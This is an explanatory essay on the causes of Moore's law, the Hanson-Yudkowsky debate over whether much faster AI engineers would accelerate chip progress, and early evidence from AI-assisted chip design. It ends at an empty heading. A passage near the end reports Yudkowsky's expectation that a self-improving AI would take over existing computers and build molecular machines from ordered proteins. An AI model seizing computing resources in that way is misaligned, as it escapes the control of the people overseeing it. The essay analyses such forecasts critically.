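Only the first adjustment uses data from chip firms. The talent adjustment is extrapolated from studies of mathematically gifted young people. Guzey and colleagues call the exercise hypothetical and think the number of researchers needed is extremely unlikely to have stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believes the same number of equally good researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005.

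The point about talent still has some force, because pay varies much less than ability. Bloom and colleagues argue that salaries already correct for talent, since less able researchers earn less. But according to Guzey and colleagues, Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average man with a degree.

All four adjustments would raise r. If effective effort rose only fourfold, it doubled twice while transistor counts doubled 21.5 times, and r would be almost 11. So if these critics are right, the returns to extra research were even higher than Bloom and colleagues found.

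Nintil raised a different possibility, that some companies had become worse at research. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015 and AMD's rose 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors improved much more in the following years. But AMD's chips came to depend on TSMC's research as well as AMD's own. After trying other combinations of firms, Nintil concluded that no plausible combination would make research productivity constant.

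The choice of output measure matters more. Soft Machines' blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that people who buy computers care about computing power, not the number of transistors. The speed of a single processor grew by 52% a year from 1984 to 2003, then by 23%, and by only 9% from 2011 to 2014. By this measure, the inflation-adjusted research spending needed for each doubling rose by about 18% a year. If effort kept growing by 6.8% a year, the 9% rate implies an r of about 1.3. TSMC's latest process generations, which increased density by 6 to 9% a year, give much the same result.

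Kressel warns in *The end of Moore's Law?* that density has become too narrow a measure, because much of the progress now comes from packaging, three-dimensional structures and faster connections between chips. The price-performance of AI chips has grown by about 32% a year since the early 2010s, which would give an r of about 4 if effort grew at the same rate as before. Nobody has measured how fast the effort behind AI chips grew, and it may have been much faster. Anyone who uses r to forecast AI progress therefore has to decide which output matters, since the historical figure of five applies only to transistors.

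Patents offer a way to count ideas separately from growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that firms' patents per unit of research rose, while average growth, controlling for patents, fell. Their study is not specific to chipmakers. If chipmakers follow the same pattern, they may be finding plenty of ideas and spending more to get the same improvement from them, as the fabrication account would predict. But firms may also be patenting smaller ideas than they used to.

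### Learning by doing

Improvement may also come from making more chips. This learning by doing mainly raises yield, the share of chips that work, because engineers learn more about what goes wrong with each batch. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, note that up to 90% of chips can be faulty early in production and fewer than 10% later. They cite an estimate that yield problems made up roughly 80% of the cost of making one type of memory chip in 1982.

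Their study covers seven generations of DRAM, the main memory used in computers, from 1974 to 1992. They had quarterly sales for 32 firms but no data on production costs, so they estimated costs from prices, market shares and how strongly demand responds to price. Prices alone would not show how costs changed, because prices also fall when competitors arrive. One firm usually introduces a new generation, and up to 20 others may sell it later.

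Chip costs fell by an average of 20% each time experience doubled, with estimates from 10% to 27% for different types of chip. At the average rate, a firm has to increase its experience about 8.6-fold to halve its costs. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one, whichever country the rival was in.

Experience with one generation of DRAM chips helped much less with the next. Irwin and Klenow found that it carried over meaningfully in only two of seven cases, from 4-kilobit to 16-kilobit chips and from 256-kilobit to 1-megabit chips. When the 64-kilobit generation arrived, seven companies without earlier DRAM experience successfully entered the market, while five others left.

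Learning by doing has a serious weakness as an explanation of Moore's law because it can explain why each generation of chips gets cheaper after its launch, but not why a denser one follows. *Moore's Law and Learning by Doing*, an economics paper, attributes computer makers' growing efficiency to accumulated production experience. That would require experience to stay useful as products change, and the DRAM data mostly suggest that it doesn't.

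Even the 20% figure is uncertain, because experience and time increase together. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady trend over time, the average barely changed, but the estimate fell to 1.3% for 1-megabit chips and rose to 31.5% for 4-megabit chips. These swings suggest that the data cannot reliably separate experience from other kinds of progress. They also had no data on research that firms did after production began, so some of the apparent learning may have come from that research.

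Later work suggests that experience has a smaller and less automatic effect. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* also uses DRAM data and finds less learning after accounting for firms making several products at once. Learning was fastest early in a product's life. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that costs fell because engineers deliberately worked on yield, not simply because factories produced more.

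If that is right, production supplies the wafers and their faults, but people still have to study them. Learning by doing is then mostly fabrication engineering, and faster thinking could speed up some of that learning.

The same study finds that a firm loses some of what it has learned when it moves a process to another factory. The loss may not be large for an experienced company. TSMC's new plant in Arizona was reportedly on track to meet its 2025 production targets, although many observers had expected it to fail because they thought chipmaking depended heavily on experience (Goldberg 2024). But TSMC already knew how to run the process in Taiwan, and moving a known process is much easier than developing a new one.

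### The rising cost of tools and factories

Gordon Moore came to think that money would limit hardware progress. In his 1995 lecture, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, he recalled that a piece of production equipment cost about $12,000 when he co-founded Intel in 1968, and he expected one to cost $12 million within a couple of years. That is a thousandfold increase, or about 27% a year. Machines processed no more wafers per hour than in 1968, but each wafer had 16 times the area, so equipment cost per unit of silicon had risen about 60-fold. Chips still got cheaper because each piece of silicon held so many more transistors.

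Factories needed more of these machines because chips had more layers. Moore reported that plants then under construction would cost over $2 billion, and that work on the first $3 billion plant would start by 1998. Chipmakers had previously offset part of the rising cost by raising yields and keeping machines busier, but he saw little room left to improve either.

Revenue could not keep up for long. The industry's sales had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and on trend would reach 1% around 2005 and 10% around 2025. Moore doubted that sales could go much above 1%. He concluded that "financial realities" would increasingly control the rate of technical progress, however good the engineers' work was.

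Costs have kept rising, but more slowly. An extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine could cost $150 million in 2021, 12.5 times Moore's figure for the late 1990s, or growth of about 11% a year. Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new factory at about $20 billion, up nearly 8% a year from Moore's $3 billion plant. The comparison is rough because none of these figures allows for inflation and a factory's cost also depends on its size. But it suggests the industry found ways to slow the cost growth that worried Moore.

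Rising costs have clearly reduced the number of companies able to compete. Soft Machines counts four at the 10-nanometre generation, and three after GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer, decided not to continue. It is less clear that these costs delayed the leaders, because a firm with fewer rivals can spread the cost of its research and factories over more sales.

If money limits the pace of progress, a sudden rise in demand should bring new process generations sooner. Spending on AI chips has recently grown about 1.7-fold a year, but the interval between TSMC's generations has lengthened from two years to about three. This counts against the view that a lack of money was delaying new generations, but it isn't conclusive, because a generation takes years to develop and TSMC began work on the current ones before most of the extra money arrived. Generations that start production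 after 2028 will provide a better test.

### Moore's law as a timetable

Moore's law may also have affected progress by giving companies a shared schedule. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020), Moore used it to drive innovation, sell Fairchild's and Intel's chips and beat competitors. Because Intel depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment, Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They also set up national and later international roadmaps that specified what the industry needed to develop and by when.

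A shared target date lets companies that depend on each other invest with less risk. A new lithography machine is of little use without suitable masks and light-sensitive coatings, and the companies that make those will not invest if they expect the machine to be late. A supplier has no customers if it finishes two years early and can delay everyone else if it finishes two years late. Under a shared schedule, one company would achieve little by working faster unless its suppliers did too.

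Shared research can also reduce the cost. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, argue that governments may have good reason to encourage research on chip manufacturing because some production knowledge leaks to competitors. SEMATECH was one attempt to organise such research jointly.

The record does not fit the idea that the industry simply worked to targets set by Moore's law. Moore based his 1975 target on the technology, and component counts then grew faster than the target. Line widths had been shrinking at a steady rate for about three decades before the industry drew up its roadmaps in the 1990s.

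Setting a target also does not make an unfinished process work. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography reached volume production 14 years after the date the roadmap had set for a new kind of lithography. Intel had strong reasons to keep to the timetable it had promoted, but its 10-nanometre process was three years late.

The timetable could still have slowed progress. Companies that can easily meet a target have little reason to beat it, especially if their suppliers aren't ready. The long wait for the FinFET is consistent with this, although companies may simply have wanted to avoid unnecessary expense.

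### Observations that could separate the explanations

Comparing the date when a process is ready with the date when volume production starts would help show what sets the pace. If planning or money does, finished processes should often wait for customers or a scheduled date. If fabrication engineering does, production should start as soon as yields are high enough, and dates should slip when yields are poor.

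The start of production for TSMC's A16 process depends on customers, while Intel's 10-nanometre process had to wait for better yields. Companies announce when they start production but rarely say when they could have started, so collecting both dates for many generations and firms would be difficult, and nobody has done it.

The industry's research spending, adjusted for inflation, levelled off around 2000 and rose again from 2010, according to a chart by Soft Machines. With an r of 5, ten years of flat effort should have slowed growth in transistor counts from 35% to about 21% a year, or from doubling every two years to every 3.4. Bloom and colleagues describe growth as steady throughout. If both the chart and this description are accurate, progress depended less on effort than their model implies, at least over a decade.

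But neither is precise enough to settle the matter. Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate, and their list of firms may have missed spending that moved elsewhere. Growth in computing power did slow in those years, but that could also be because smaller transistors stopped bringing gains in speed. A better test would measure transistor counts year by year and allow several years for research to reach products, but no published study appears to have done this.

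To test learning by doing, economists need a change in output that has nothing to do with technology. A 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan caused such a change by leading Japanese companies to make fewer memory chips. Irwin and Klenow estimate that it reduced the companies' output of 64- and 256-kilobit chips about as much as a 25% rise in their costs would have. If learning depends on volume, Japanese costs should afterwards have fallen more slowly than those of other firms, but Irwin and Klenow did not use the agreement to check this.

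Resolving the dispute between ideas and fabrication engineering would require more detailed budgets. If a company reported separately what it spent on chip design, on process engineers' time, and on test wafers and machines, economists could see which kind of spending had to grow fastest to keep chips improving. Nintil's calculation for TSMC and the equipment makers comes closest, but it combines engineers' time with the cost of their experiments. Faster thinking would reduce engineers' time much more than the cost of experiments.

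## Would faster engineers mean a faster Moore's law?

Nobody has measured what much faster thinking would do to the chip industry, because until recently all its engineers were human and thought at roughly the same speed. People have mostly argued about it with thought experiments. The best known come from a 2008 blog debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist, about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. One of their test cases was Moore's law, which Yudkowsky used loosely to mean a doubling of computing speed about every 18 months.

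In the 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined either giving Intel's engineers much faster computers or making the engineers themselves much faster. He expected faster computers to make almost no difference and faster engineers to make an enormous one.

### Faster computers for the same engineers

Tim Tyler, a reader of the blog, argued that Moore's law already involved feedback, since engineers use today's computers to develop tomorrow's. Yudkowsky thought this feedback was real but very weak, and compared it to buying a single bond. A man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond may get an extra $500 a year, but that extra income never grows. To get compound growth, he has to keep reinvesting part of his earnings. One can tell the two cases apart by giving him $10,000 and seeing whether his later earnings rise much.

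The equivalent test for Intel in 2008 was to imagine giving its engineers computers from 1998, or sealed computers from 2018 that contained none of 2018's knowledge. At one doubling every 18 months, these would be about 100 times slower or faster than the computers of 2008. Yudkowsky guessed that "not all that much happens", and that the doubling time would become perhaps 19 months with the slower computers or 17 with the faster ones. That would mean computers 100 times as fast sped up progress by only about 6%. He reasoned that Intel probably spent little on computers compared with salaries and factories, so computing power was unlikely to be what held it back. But he had never worked at Intel, and he invited corrections from anyone who had.

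A commenter called Jed, who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, thought that progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. One of his examples was the critical path, the slowest route a signal takes through a chip, which limits the chip's speed. Engineers find these paths with physical simulations, and better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. In another example, from chip fabrication, a colleague had worked out how to watch a running chip under an electron microscope and had written much of the software for it. He used this tool to find the source of serious process faults that nobody else had been able to diagnose.

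When Yudkowsky asked for a rough number, Jed estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel would get through design cycles hundreds of times faster. He was much less sure about process development, which he had never done. It requires a lot of physical experimentation, much of which would not go any faster, so he assumed "very conservatively" that computing power would have no effect on it.

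The fabrication process determines how many transistors fit on a chip, so if it does not improve any faster, Moore's law in the strict sense does not speed up. Jed thought Intel would instead use its faster simulations to try more radical designs with the same number of transistors. For example, only about a tenth of a chip's devices changed state in any clock cycle, so designers could have made more of them work at once. With much slower computers, Intel would have had to keep wider design margins and release new designs less often.

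Jed's figure for design looks too high because he kept the designers the same, and people do much of the work in a design cycle. Siemens' survey found that checking the design takes about half of a chip project's time. Even if all of that checking were simulation that became instant, the project would go only twice as fast, not hundreds of times faster. But his broader point has held up well. Between 2012 and 2024, Nvidia's designers got far more out of each transistor in AI work, much as he would have expected from engineers with plenty of computing power and room to experiment.

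Another commenter, apparently Phil Goetz, strongly believed that the bottleneck was figuring out how to make the smaller circuits of each new generation "work reliably", rather than chip design. He thought that once Intel could do that, it could probably get a faster chip by reusing the old design. Jed objected that circuits behave differently when they shrink. The critical paths move, partly unpredictably, so engineers have to simulate the design again. Both can be right, since a company needs a working process before it can sell a smaller chip, and it needs new simulations to get the most out of that chip.

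It is also unclear why Intel didn't buy more computers if it needed them so badly. Jed answered that more processors are a poor substitute for faster ones, because few people can write software that divides a job efficiently among many processors. If so, progress should have suffered when single-processor speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s. But transistor counts kept doubling, which suggests that single-processor speed was not the main limit. Jed replied that programmers had gradually learned to spread work over dozens or hundreds of processors. But if they could do that, Intel could have beaten Moore's law by buying more computers, and it apparently did not think this was worth the money.

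Tyler objected instead that the test was too narrow. Faster chips also help the people who write Intel's software, make its equipment and publish information that its engineers use. A test that changed only the computers inside Intel would miss these effects. He was probably right that the feedback is stronger than a test on one company would show, but nobody in the debate estimated how much stronger.

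### Engineers who run on the chips they make

For the other thought experiment, Yudkowsky imagined that Intel's engineers were uploads, meaning human minds copied into software. They run on the chips that Intel produces, so they think faster whenever chips get faster. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and used it only to show what a strong feedback loop does. The argument has four premises:

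- Developing a better chip takes a certain amount of work, rather than a certain number of years.
- Human engineers have always worked at a constant speed, so the historical record would look the same whether progress depended on years or on work.
- Uploaded engineers work faster in proportion to the speed of their chips.
- Everything else they depend on, including hands, sensors, factories and customers, speeds up by the same factor.

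If all four are true, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The engineers need 18 months for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the next 18 months' worth of work takes them 9 months, and the one after that takes 4.5. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

An infinite number of doublings would therefore fit into three years.

Yudkowsky also gave a continuous version, in which the engineers speed up all the time instead of in jumps. Let t be calendar time and y the amount of working time the engineers have experienced. Choose the unit of time so that chip speed s grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) per unit of work, starting from s = 1. With a doubling time of 18 months, one unit is 26 months. For human engineers y = t, so

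s = e^y = e^t

which is ordinary exponential growth. Uploaded engineers gain working time at a rate equal to the speed of their chips:

dy/dt = s = e^y

To solve this, move the terms in y to one side and integrate:

e^(−y) dy = dt

e^(−y) = C − t

y = −ln(C − t)

Since y = 0 at the start, the constant C is 1, and the speed of the chips is

s = 1 / (1 − t)

This becomes infinite at t = 1, or after 26 months. The first doubling takes 13 months, the next 6.5, and so on. The total is shorter than 36 months because the engineers start to benefit before each doubling is complete.

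Nothing can really become infinite, and Yudkowsky expected physical limits to stop the growth at some very high level. He also showed how to handle other forecasts. Replace e^y with any function R(y) that describes how chip speed depends on the work done:

dy/dt = R(y)

Suppose human engineers would have been stuck for ten years before their next breakthrough. If uploaded engineers thought 64 times as fast by then, they would still experience ten years of being stuck, but only about eight weeks would pass in the outside world.

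The 26-month result depends on the form of R(y), which assumes that each doubling of chip speed takes the same amount of work. If speed rose only in proportion to the work done, the feedback would turn this steady growth into exponential growth, and speed would not become infinite in finite time. If speed rose less than proportionally, growth would be slower than exponential.

The amount of engineering work behind Moore's law grew over time. Engineers themselves may not have become faster, but there were more of them, and better software let each one do more. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. So some of the exponential growth came from this increase in work, and progress would have slowed if the workforce had stayed constant.

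The returns to research, r, offer a way to correct for the growing effort. Replace e^y with (y/Y)^r, where Y is the research already done, measured in years of work at today's rate. If effort has long grown at 6.8% a year, Y is 1/0.068, or about 15 years. Chip speed then becomes infinite after

Y / (r − 1)

With an r of 5, the estimate for transistor counts, this takes 3.7 years instead of 26 months. With an r of 1.3, which fits the slow growth in single-processor speed in the early 2010s, it takes 49 years. If r is 1 or less, it never happens. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds up fairly well after the correction if transistor counts are the right measure of chip speed, but poorly if single-processor speed is. All these figures still assume that factories speed up as much as the engineers do.

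### Does progress depend on the calendar?

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extending technological trends far into the future. Kurzweil had a graph of how much computing $1,000 would buy, with computers equal to one human brain, a thousand brains and eventually a billion brains all on the same trend line. Yudkowsky asked him, apparently in 2001, whether it made sense to continue the same line once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power as a human brain.

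By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil replied that Moore's law would continue because of those minds. He also seemed to suggest that improving chips might become harder at the same rate as the minds became better at it, so the trend would stay the same. Yudkowsky noted that this answer was off the cuff and that Kurzweil seems to have changed his position since.

Yudkowsky argued instead that each better chip requires more knowledge and better manufacturing than the last, and that Moore's law records how quickly human engineers have met these rising demands. Faster engineers should meet them sooner. For the trend to continue unchanged, chips would have to become suddenly harder to improve just when AI systems started doing the research, and by just enough to offset their extra speed. He saw no reason to expect such a coincidence.

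He added that steadily rising difficulty could not hold faster engineers to the old trend. If difficulty rose steeply enough to cancel out the benefit of faster minds, progress by human engineers, who did not get faster, should have fallen below exponential growth. This argument is too strong, because the industry kept adding engineers, which could have offset a steep rise in difficulty. But the r of about 5 accounts for the added effort and still implies a fairly gentle rise, at least for transistor counts.

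Hanson distrusted this kind of reasoning. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he wrote that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and abstractions. He wanted people to show that an idea works on familiar cases before applying it to a distant future. Nobody had measured "difficulty" or "knowledge" the way people can count transistors on a chip, and choosing different hidden quantities might give a completely different forecast.

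Hanson preferred the outside view, which compares a new development with similar ones in the past. He compared the arrival of machine intelligence with the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought a much higher growth rate. He concluded that after the next such change, the world economy might take between a week and a month to double. So he too expected extremely fast growth, and he disagreed with Yudkowsky largely about method and about whether one AI could pull ahead of everyone else.

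In reply, Yudkowsky drew on an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a stable relationship between unemployment and inflation, but it shifted when the central bank changed its policy, because people changed their expectations too. Lucas concluded that a trend is a poor guide once conditions change, unless one understands what caused it. Likewise, all the data on Moore's law come from a world with human engineers. Yudkowsky also complained that people who take the outside view choose different comparisons and get different answers, as Kurzweil and Hanson did. But he conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and can go wrong in many ways.

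His most vivid argument was an extreme case. Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and the brain uses about a million times as much energy per operation as physics requires. It should therefore be possible to build minds that think a million times as fast as people and get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. He asked whether such minds would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips.

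It is very hard to believe that 18 months of hardware progress would still take 18 months if engineers thought a million times faster, so Yudkowsky's example is good evidence that the passage of time alone does not set the pace. It is much weaker evidence of how fast such minds would progress, because he limited the speed-up to thinking that does not involve waiting for the outside world. If work of every kind went a million times faster, 18 months of progress would take 47 seconds. But a 120-day run through a factory would still take 120 days, which these minds would experience as about 330,000 years. The true answer lies somewhere between 47 seconds and 18 months, and the example can't narrow that range.

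Bloom and colleagues later supplied some of the measurement Hanson had asked for, since their metric, research productivity, is a kind of difficulty curve. But it does not fully answer him, because nobody knows how progress would respond if only the thinking part of research sped up.

### What the model leaves out

Hanson, an economist, also criticised the growth equation. According to Hanson and Yudkowsky, he called it "extremely stark" because it omitted what even the simplest standard growth models include. He did not list the omissions, but such models normally include capital (machines and buildings), labour and the share of income that people invest. Yudkowsky's equation has only one input, the engineers' working time.

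For chips this is a serious omission. A new factory costs about $20 billion, and faster engineers alone do not bring in the money any sooner. Yudkowsky avoided the problem by assuming that everyone else, including investors and customers, also runs on the chips, so the whole economy speeds up together. This makes the equation consistent, but a poor guide to a world in which engineers speed up and most of their customers do not.

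Hanson also pointed out that things can improve one another in a loop without growth accelerating. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and early versions of several other modern computing tools in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools. His ideas were far ahead of their time, but the team never became dramatically more productive. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

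Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had been too weak, because each improvement did too little to speed up the next. To tell a strong loop from a weak one, he proposed changing the input and observing the output, as in the test with the $10,000. The uploaded engineers, if given chips from six doublings in the future, would work 64 (2^6) times as fast. He thought a similar gift to human engineers would shorten their doubling time by about a month. Hanson answered that he did not know where a "fractional" effect ended and a "tremendous" one began, and did not see how to extend the distinction from a very simple model to a realistic one.

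When Yudkowsky criticised Hanson for modelling an economy of uploaded workers without allowing for faster or better minds, Hanson answered that leaving important factors out of a model does not mean one thinks they are negligible, and that including them all is usually impossible. That is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's equation too. But the equation is useful for forecasting chips only if the missing factors would not change the answer much, and accounting for factories almost certainly would.

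### Hands, sensors and factories

Yudkowsky knew that the assumption about factories was a strong one, and *Sustained Strong Recursion* includes a substitute for cases where it fails. If researchers spend their time waiting for equipment, then the speed of the equipment should go into the equation instead of the speed of the chips:

dy/dt = R_sm(y)

Here R_sm is the speed of sensors and manipulators, the devices researchers use to observe and change things, and y is now the amount of work done with them. If the equipment never gets faster, R_sm stays at 1, y equals t, and Moore's law continues as before, however fast the engineers think.

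Suppose equipment doubles in speed after every ten years' worth of work, while chips still double after every 18 months' worth. The first doubling of chip speed would then take 17 months, and the tenth about 7. Progress would still accelerate, but far more slowly than in the original version, where the tenth doubling takes less than a day in the continuous case.

New chips also have to be made before anyone can run on them. One manufacturing run now takes 23 to 32 weeks, while the third doubling in Yudkowsky's simple series takes 4.5 months, or about 20 weeks. If manufacturing didn't speed up, the engineers would finish their work for that doubling before the factory finished a single run of chips.

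By 2013, Yudkowsky took the problem more seriously. He wrote that sensors and manipulators had been improving more slowly than computers, so researchers who thought very fast would soon be waiting for "clumsy robotic hands" to carry out their experiments. He gave particle physics and astronomy as fields where researchers already wait for equipment. If all astronomers thought twice as fast, astronomy might progress no faster, because telescope time would still be scarce.

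He nevertheless thought that most research was limited by thinking, because most laboratories close overnight. If instruments were the bottleneck, he argued, nobody would leave them idle while the researchers slept. Some readers disagreed and described laboratories where experiments or computer programs ran all night. Chip factories also run day and night, so this test suggests that they, like telescopes, are limited by their equipment. But the test is weak for process development. A factory runs at night mainly because its machines are too expensive to leave idle, and its engineers may still take weeks to work out why the last test wafers failed.

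Yudkowsky also expected investment to move to whatever was holding progress back. While researchers' brains were the slowest part of the process, companies had little reason to pay for faster equipment, so its slow improvement in the past may be a poor guide to how fast it could improve. This fits chipmaking reasonably well, since a company could shorten factory runs by paying for spare capacity. He acknowledged, however, that building better equipment takes time, which could slow an AI's growth even if every company wanted the equipment urgently.

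In the end he expected an advanced AI to bypass chip factories. It might work out how proteins fold, order custom proteins from laboratories by email and use them to build molecular machines that could make much better computers. AI systems have since become very good at predicting protein structures, but no such machines have followed. This is some evidence against his view that the machines would come soon after, although he had in mind a much more capable AI than these systems.

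Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky, the leading advocate of the argument about faster engineers, no longer believed that Moore's law would matter much to a self-improving AI. He expected better algorithms to contribute more, and he thought an AI would first take over existing computers because new chip factories would be too slow. An investment that grows by 0.1% an hour would multiply more than 6,000-fold in a year if the gains continued, so it beats one that returns 100-fold in the same time.

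### When only part of the work speeds up

Most of the disagreement comes down to how much of the work would get faster. Let p be the share of a project's time that speeds up and k the factor by which it does. The rest of the project takes as long as before. If the tasks follow one another, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As k grows, p/k approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p).

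A participant in a 2012 forum discussion applied this reasoning to Jed's comments. If each year of progress requires a month of unavoidable computation, he argued, progress could speed up by a factor of 12 at most, even if the human work took no time. He thought this would be pretty fast, though not the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky had in mind.

Faster chips may not shorten the month of computation, because each new generation of chips is more complex than the last and takes more computation to simulate. Jed had observed that design cycles stayed about the same length while both chips and the computers used to design them improved enormously. If that pattern continues, the computation will keep taking about a month.

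The table shows how the limit depends on the share of time that stays fixed.

| Share of time that cannot speed up | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest goes 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 8.3% (one month a year) | 5.7 | 11.9 | 12 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Making engineers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress much more than making them 10 times as fast if only 1% of development time is fixed, but only slightly more if half of it is.

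If each doubling includes a fixed delay, Yudkowsky's series also no longer reaches infinite computing speed in a finite time. The next table repeats his calculation step by step, keeping part of each 18-month doubling at a fixed length. All figures are in months.

| | No fixed time | 1.5 months fixed | 9 months fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Second doubling | 9 | 9.8 | 13.5 |
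| Third doubling | 4.5 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| Fourth doubling | 2.3 | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| Total for ten doublings | 36 | 48 | 108 |
| Total for twenty doublings | 36 | 63 | 198 |

With human engineers, ten doublings would take 180 months and twenty would take 360. Even a small fixed delay in each doubling eventually turns the runaway growth back into ordinary exponential growth, though at a higher rate. If the delay were 1.5 months, chips would end up doubling about every six weeks, which would still transform the industry. If it were 9 months, progress would end up only twice as fast as with human engineers.

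The formula can be too optimistic, because it assumes that engineers alternate between thinking and waiting. In practice, they do much of their thinking while wafers are in the factory. If a project needs 12 months of factory runs and 6 months of thinking, and all the thinking happens during the runs, the project takes 12 months. Faster thinking would then save no time unless it changed what the engineers did.

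It can also be too pessimistic, since engineers who think more may need fewer experiments. Yudkowsky suggested picturing a fast AI as a whole civilisation locked in a box, with plenty of time to squeeze every possible conclusion out of each piece of data. If such engineers needed only one run for every m that people need, the speed-up would be

1 / ((1 − p)/m + p/k)

and its limit would rise to m / (1 − p).

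For engineers who already think very quickly, m therefore matters far more than k. In the earlier example of a 30-month process development programme, speeding up analysis a millionfold instead of a thousandfold would save less than a day, while halving the number of runs would save ten months.

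## What AI has sped up in chipmaking so far

AI systems now do part of chip engineers' work, so some of what Yudkowsky and Hanson could only argue about in 2008 can be observed. This is only a partial test, because human engineers still direct the work and companies have published much more about using AI to design chips than about using it to manufacture them.

### Nine months or sixteen

The best-documented case is Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI designed for itself. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, which turns customers' designs into manufacturable silicon, for inference, which means running trained AI models. When OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño on 24 June, the announcement's summary gave the time "from design to production" as nine months. The body of the announcement gives nine months from initial design to tape-out, which must be correct, because OpenAI had only engineering samples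 in its laboratory at the time.

The nine-month figure also depends on when the count starts. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's conference talk in August, the nine months began with the first RTL, the code that describes a chip's circuits. OpenAI had settled on an architectural concept before then, in late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the hiring of the team in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025 in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

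Estimates of the normal time vary just as much. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives one and a half to two years for designing such a chip from scratch, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out. The nine months leave out the work on the architecture, so comparing them with either figure would be misleading. Jalapeño took about a year from concept to tape-out, so OpenAI probably saved between six months and two years.

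### What the AI did

OpenAI's engineers began using o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in early 2025. According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Richard Ho, who leads the hardware programme, later said the engineers started hundreds of AI agents at a time and left them running overnight. Their tasks were to check the design, shrink circuits and fix timing so that every signal arrives within its clock cycle. The agents read the logs, looked for the cause of each failure, changed the settings and reran the design software.

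A speed-up helps most in this part of chip design, because checking alone takes about half of a typical project. Some of the gain may simply come from the longer working day, since nobody has to wait until morning to find out why a simulation failed at midnight. Faster checking also let the team keep improving the chip for longer. ServeTheHome reports that engineers made major changes up to the day they froze the circuit code.

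AI also made the circuits better. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* lists improvements over human designs of 56% for a 16-bit multiplier, 21% for a block that multiplies and sums 4-bit numbers, and 10% for a circuit that adds up 32-bit numbers. It is unclear whether these gains are in power, speed or area.

The area figures are easier to interpret. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that changes proposed by its models had reduced logic area by 10% in the chip's matrix unit and by about 13% in its vector unit. Its August estimate for the vector unit was 8%. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two.

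A 10% cut in area makes room for 1.11 times as many circuits, and a 13% cut for 1.15 times as many. TSMC's step from 3 to 2 nanometres took about three years and raises density to as much as 1.2 times its previous level. Measured in doublings of density, AI gained between a half and three-quarters as much in these two units as a new process generation would have. This somewhat overstates AI's contribution, because the rest of the chip did not shrink in the same way, and Shan and colleagues describe the baseline as the team's initial blocks, which human engineers might have improved too. It is also impossible to keep making cuts of this size to the same multiplier.

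OpenAI's work with AMD is better evidence on that last objection, because AMD's engineers had already optimised their circuits heavily. OpenAI's model rewrote the code for parts of AMD's next flagship graphics chip and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI equates this with a year of normal progress and says it took less than five months, which makes the work at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. AMD has already sent some of the changes for manufacturing and confirmed smaller gains on its next main processor.

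The models that helped with Jalapeño were also much weaker than today's, so a team starting a chip now could expect more help than Jalapeño's designers had. OpenAI tested five models on two small open-source processors, asking them to raise the number of instructions completed per second. A design scored zero if it gave wrong results or took up more than 16 times the original area. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average score on both processors. All five did better when designing a processor from written requirements than when improving an existing one, although some of that advantage may come from leaving out features the test did not reward.

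### How much of the credit belongs to AI

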